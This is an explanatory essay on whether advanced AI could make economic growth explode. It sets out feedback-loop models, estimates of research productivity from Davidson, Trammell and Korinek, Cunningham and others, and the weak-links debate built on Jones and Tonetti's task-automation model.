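Anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of the same AI system, which isn't possible with a person. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written at Karnofsky's prompting and published a month before *The Duplicator*, adds AI systems to the ideas feedback loop. If AI systems can replace people in both production and research, extra output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and raise output again. This version of the loop doesn't depend on people having more children, so the demographic transition doesn't break it.

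Davidson reached the same result by starting from capital. Economists usually expect each extra machine to add less output than the last, because the number of workers who can run them is limited. Machines that could do the workers' jobs would remove that limit. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, growth depends on how many new machines each machine can build in a year. If that number stays fixed, the economy grows at a fast but steady rate. If it rises, the machines might double in number one year and triple the next.

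Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also found stagnation plausible, since slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers. In a survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey gave them growth rates only for the 20th century and didn't mention advanced AI, so it is weak evidence about a world in which machines can do most jobs.

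### Digital people and AI systems

Karnofsky's digital people, detailed computer simulations of human minds, would be the closest thing to Duplicator copies. Karnofsky expects them to have a larger effect than the Duplicator, because they could run perhaps thousands of times faster than a biological person, or slowly and cheaply when there was little to do. A digital engineer could make hundreds of temporary copies of herself to learn a skill in different ways, then make many more of whichever copy learned it best.

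Digital people would have no bodies, so they might be poor substitutes for nurses or builders. Karnofsky considers this a minor problem, because the feedback loop needs only the work that produces more computers. Digital people could design chips and solar panels, and in principle robots could do the mining and manufacturing. Growth theory partly supports this. According to Trammell and Korinek, self-replicating machines could multiply rapidly even if making consumer goods still required people. But consumption might then grow much more slowly than the number of machines, and nursing could stay as scarce as before.

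Unlike digital people, AI systems aren't copies of anyone. A copied engineer can do everything the original can, including the parts of the job that nobody has written down. An AI system might write excellent software but be unable to inspect a building site. However, it is clearer who would pay to copy an AI system, because its owner keeps what it earns, whereas a Duplicator copy could leave and keep her wages. Digital people with the legal rights that Karnofsky wants for them would be more like the Duplicator copy.

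### When copying researchers is enough

AI systems may come closest to copied people in research, since much of it happens on computers. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Another five years at the same pace would raise the number of virtual researchers to 640 million.

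So many new researchers would certainly speed up progress for a while. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on λ/β, the ratio of how strongly progress responds to extra researchers to how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, but people still do everything else and their number is fixed. Output then rises in proportion to technology, A. If a constant share of output goes into research computers, research effort rises in proportion to A as well, and the growth equation becomes

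g ∝ A^(λ−β)

If AI systems work only in research, λ/β must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. With a Duplicator and a 5% land share, it need only be above 0.05, because the copies also work in factories and on farms. A 1% improvement in technology then eventually supports about 20% more people and machines, rather than only 1% more research effort.

The economy as a whole doesn't meet the stricter condition. Its λ/β is about one third, or 0.6 after correcting for the falling average ability of researchers. Using the lower figure, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would raise the long-run rate of technical progress from one third to one half of the population growth rate. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

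Computer chips and software look much more promising. Chip efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the research workforce behind it has grown a fifth as fast, which gives a λ/β of about 5. For software, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared the pace of improvement with growth in the number of researchers and found that software had probably improved faster, which would put λ/β above 1.

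Both estimates attribute all of an industry's progress to its own researchers. But chip designers also benefited from advances in other industries, and AI researchers had far more computing power for their experiments each year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count computing power as part of research effort. They cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year and that the total stock of chips grew 3.3-fold. If research effort tripled each year, the ratio for software would be between 1 and 2.1, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improved range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At the low end, the feedback loop would barely sustain itself even if AI did all the research.

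### Two calibrations of AI research

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how close this feedback loop is to becoming self-sustaining. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led the economy to a singularity within six years. Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop is probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration.

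Cunningham's team measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. They concluded that each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. A rough calculation based on reported speedups in engineers' work gives an actual figure of about 9% since coding agents arrived. That figure has been rising, so the team doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

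The two studies are compatible, because Davidson's team starts with software research already fully automated, while Cunningham's team estimates how far today's partial automation has come. Davidson's team also lets progress in one field help others and lets extra output fund more research. Cunningham's team leaves the economic loops out of its calibration, partly because they would work more slowly. The studies are not independent, since Basil Halperin is an author of both and the second builds on the mathematics of the first.

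Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration in software might not spread to the rest of the economy. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming much better at other work. Progress could also stall within software research. For example, if training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by only half.

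### The case for weak links

Many economists expect the whole economy to run into the same problem. Its weak links are the tasks that production cannot do without, however cheap everything else becomes. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert a matrix, a standard calculation, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

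Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built this idea into a growth model. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

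(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is those tasks' share of the economy. The result depends heavily on σ:

| Tasks done without limit | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | +0.5% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of the economy | +19% | +100% | +700% |

Jones's best-known example, that unlimited software would make people only 2% richer, uses the middle column. He is more pessimistic about cognitive work. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports his calculation that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, assuming that such labour makes up half of the economy's inputs. That matches a σ of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives for the latest version of the model.

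Computers provide some evidence that σ is low. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet computing still earns only a few per cent of US income. If cheap computing could easily substitute for other inputs, firms would have replaced much more of what they buy with it.

But the 19% figure applies only if the people AI displaces do no other work. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and doubled output there, the same formula would give a rise of about 140%. The 19% figure also excludes any inventions that unlimited cognitive labour might produce, including better robots.

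The full model lets workers move and new ideas improve the machines that do both production and research. To calibrate it, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how many of those tasks machines did in each year. ChatGPT estimated that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. For the model to fit both these estimates and the growth data, machines must have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In computing, the gap was 9.5 points.

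Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their conclusions depend on it. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They simulate two futures, and Charles Jones gave newer figures for both in a talk in May 2026. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year towards 3% over several decades, and people in 2060 are only about 15% richer than they would have been with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. In the March draft of the paper, income in this second future becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, so its dates are too early for an economy still growing at its usual rate.

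Long-run growth depends on how many tasks continue to need people. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth approaches 19% a year even in the slower scenario, though only after a very long time. A Duplicator would remove this constraint, because its copies could do every task that people do.

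Research has its own weak links. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who also reviewed Davidson's report, for the view that bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI automates research and development. Experiments are a likely bottleneck in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with training runs for finished models using the rest. Ten million virtual researchers would have to share the available chips for both thinking and experiments. Nobody yet knows how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and an attempt to estimate this from changes in wages and computing prices was inconclusive.

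### How fast automation would have to be

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Each time machines take over a task, people can concentrate on the tasks that are left, so the weakest links get stronger. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if capital's share of income stays stable, income per person grows at roughly

0.5% + x/(1−σ)

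where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In the March draft σ is 0.3 and x starts at 1.7% for private business and 4% for computing. For income per person to grow by 30% a year, x would have to be about 21%, so machines would take over half of the remaining human tasks roughly every three years. Workers would also have to move into new jobs at that pace, which the model assumes they do without any delay.

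The two camps therefore disagree mostly about the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor, a personal blog, attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blog expects this around 2030, whereas Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. Once robots reach that level, the blog expects weak links such as energy to limit growth, but few that involve human labour.

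The blog's main evidence is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer, but it assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern, which is the point in dispute. Jones points to the slow spread of self-driving cars, which is still under way more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race in 2005. But this one example is also weak evidence, because the robots in question would learn many jobs with the same general-purpose software.

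Trammell and Korinek think that extrapolating from today's list of tasks could make full automation seem closer than it is, because people keep inventing new and often more complex tasks. They argue that this cannot go on forever because people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities. Machines with all of those abilities could do the new tasks too. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth from AI and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive, but still did not think high confidence in explosive growth was justified.

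### AI's effect on growth in the near term

The part of the feedback loop that turns output into more AI systems is already operating on a large scale. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's net contribution to growth because much of the equipment in US data centres comes from abroad. When a company buys an imported chip, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP.

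Spending on AI also doesn't show that AI has made workers more productive, and economists disagree widely about how much it soon will. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Even the higher figure would leave growth far below 30% a year. But Trammell and Korinek point out that both analyses focus on production rather than research, so they leave out much of the feedback loop that could make growth accelerate.
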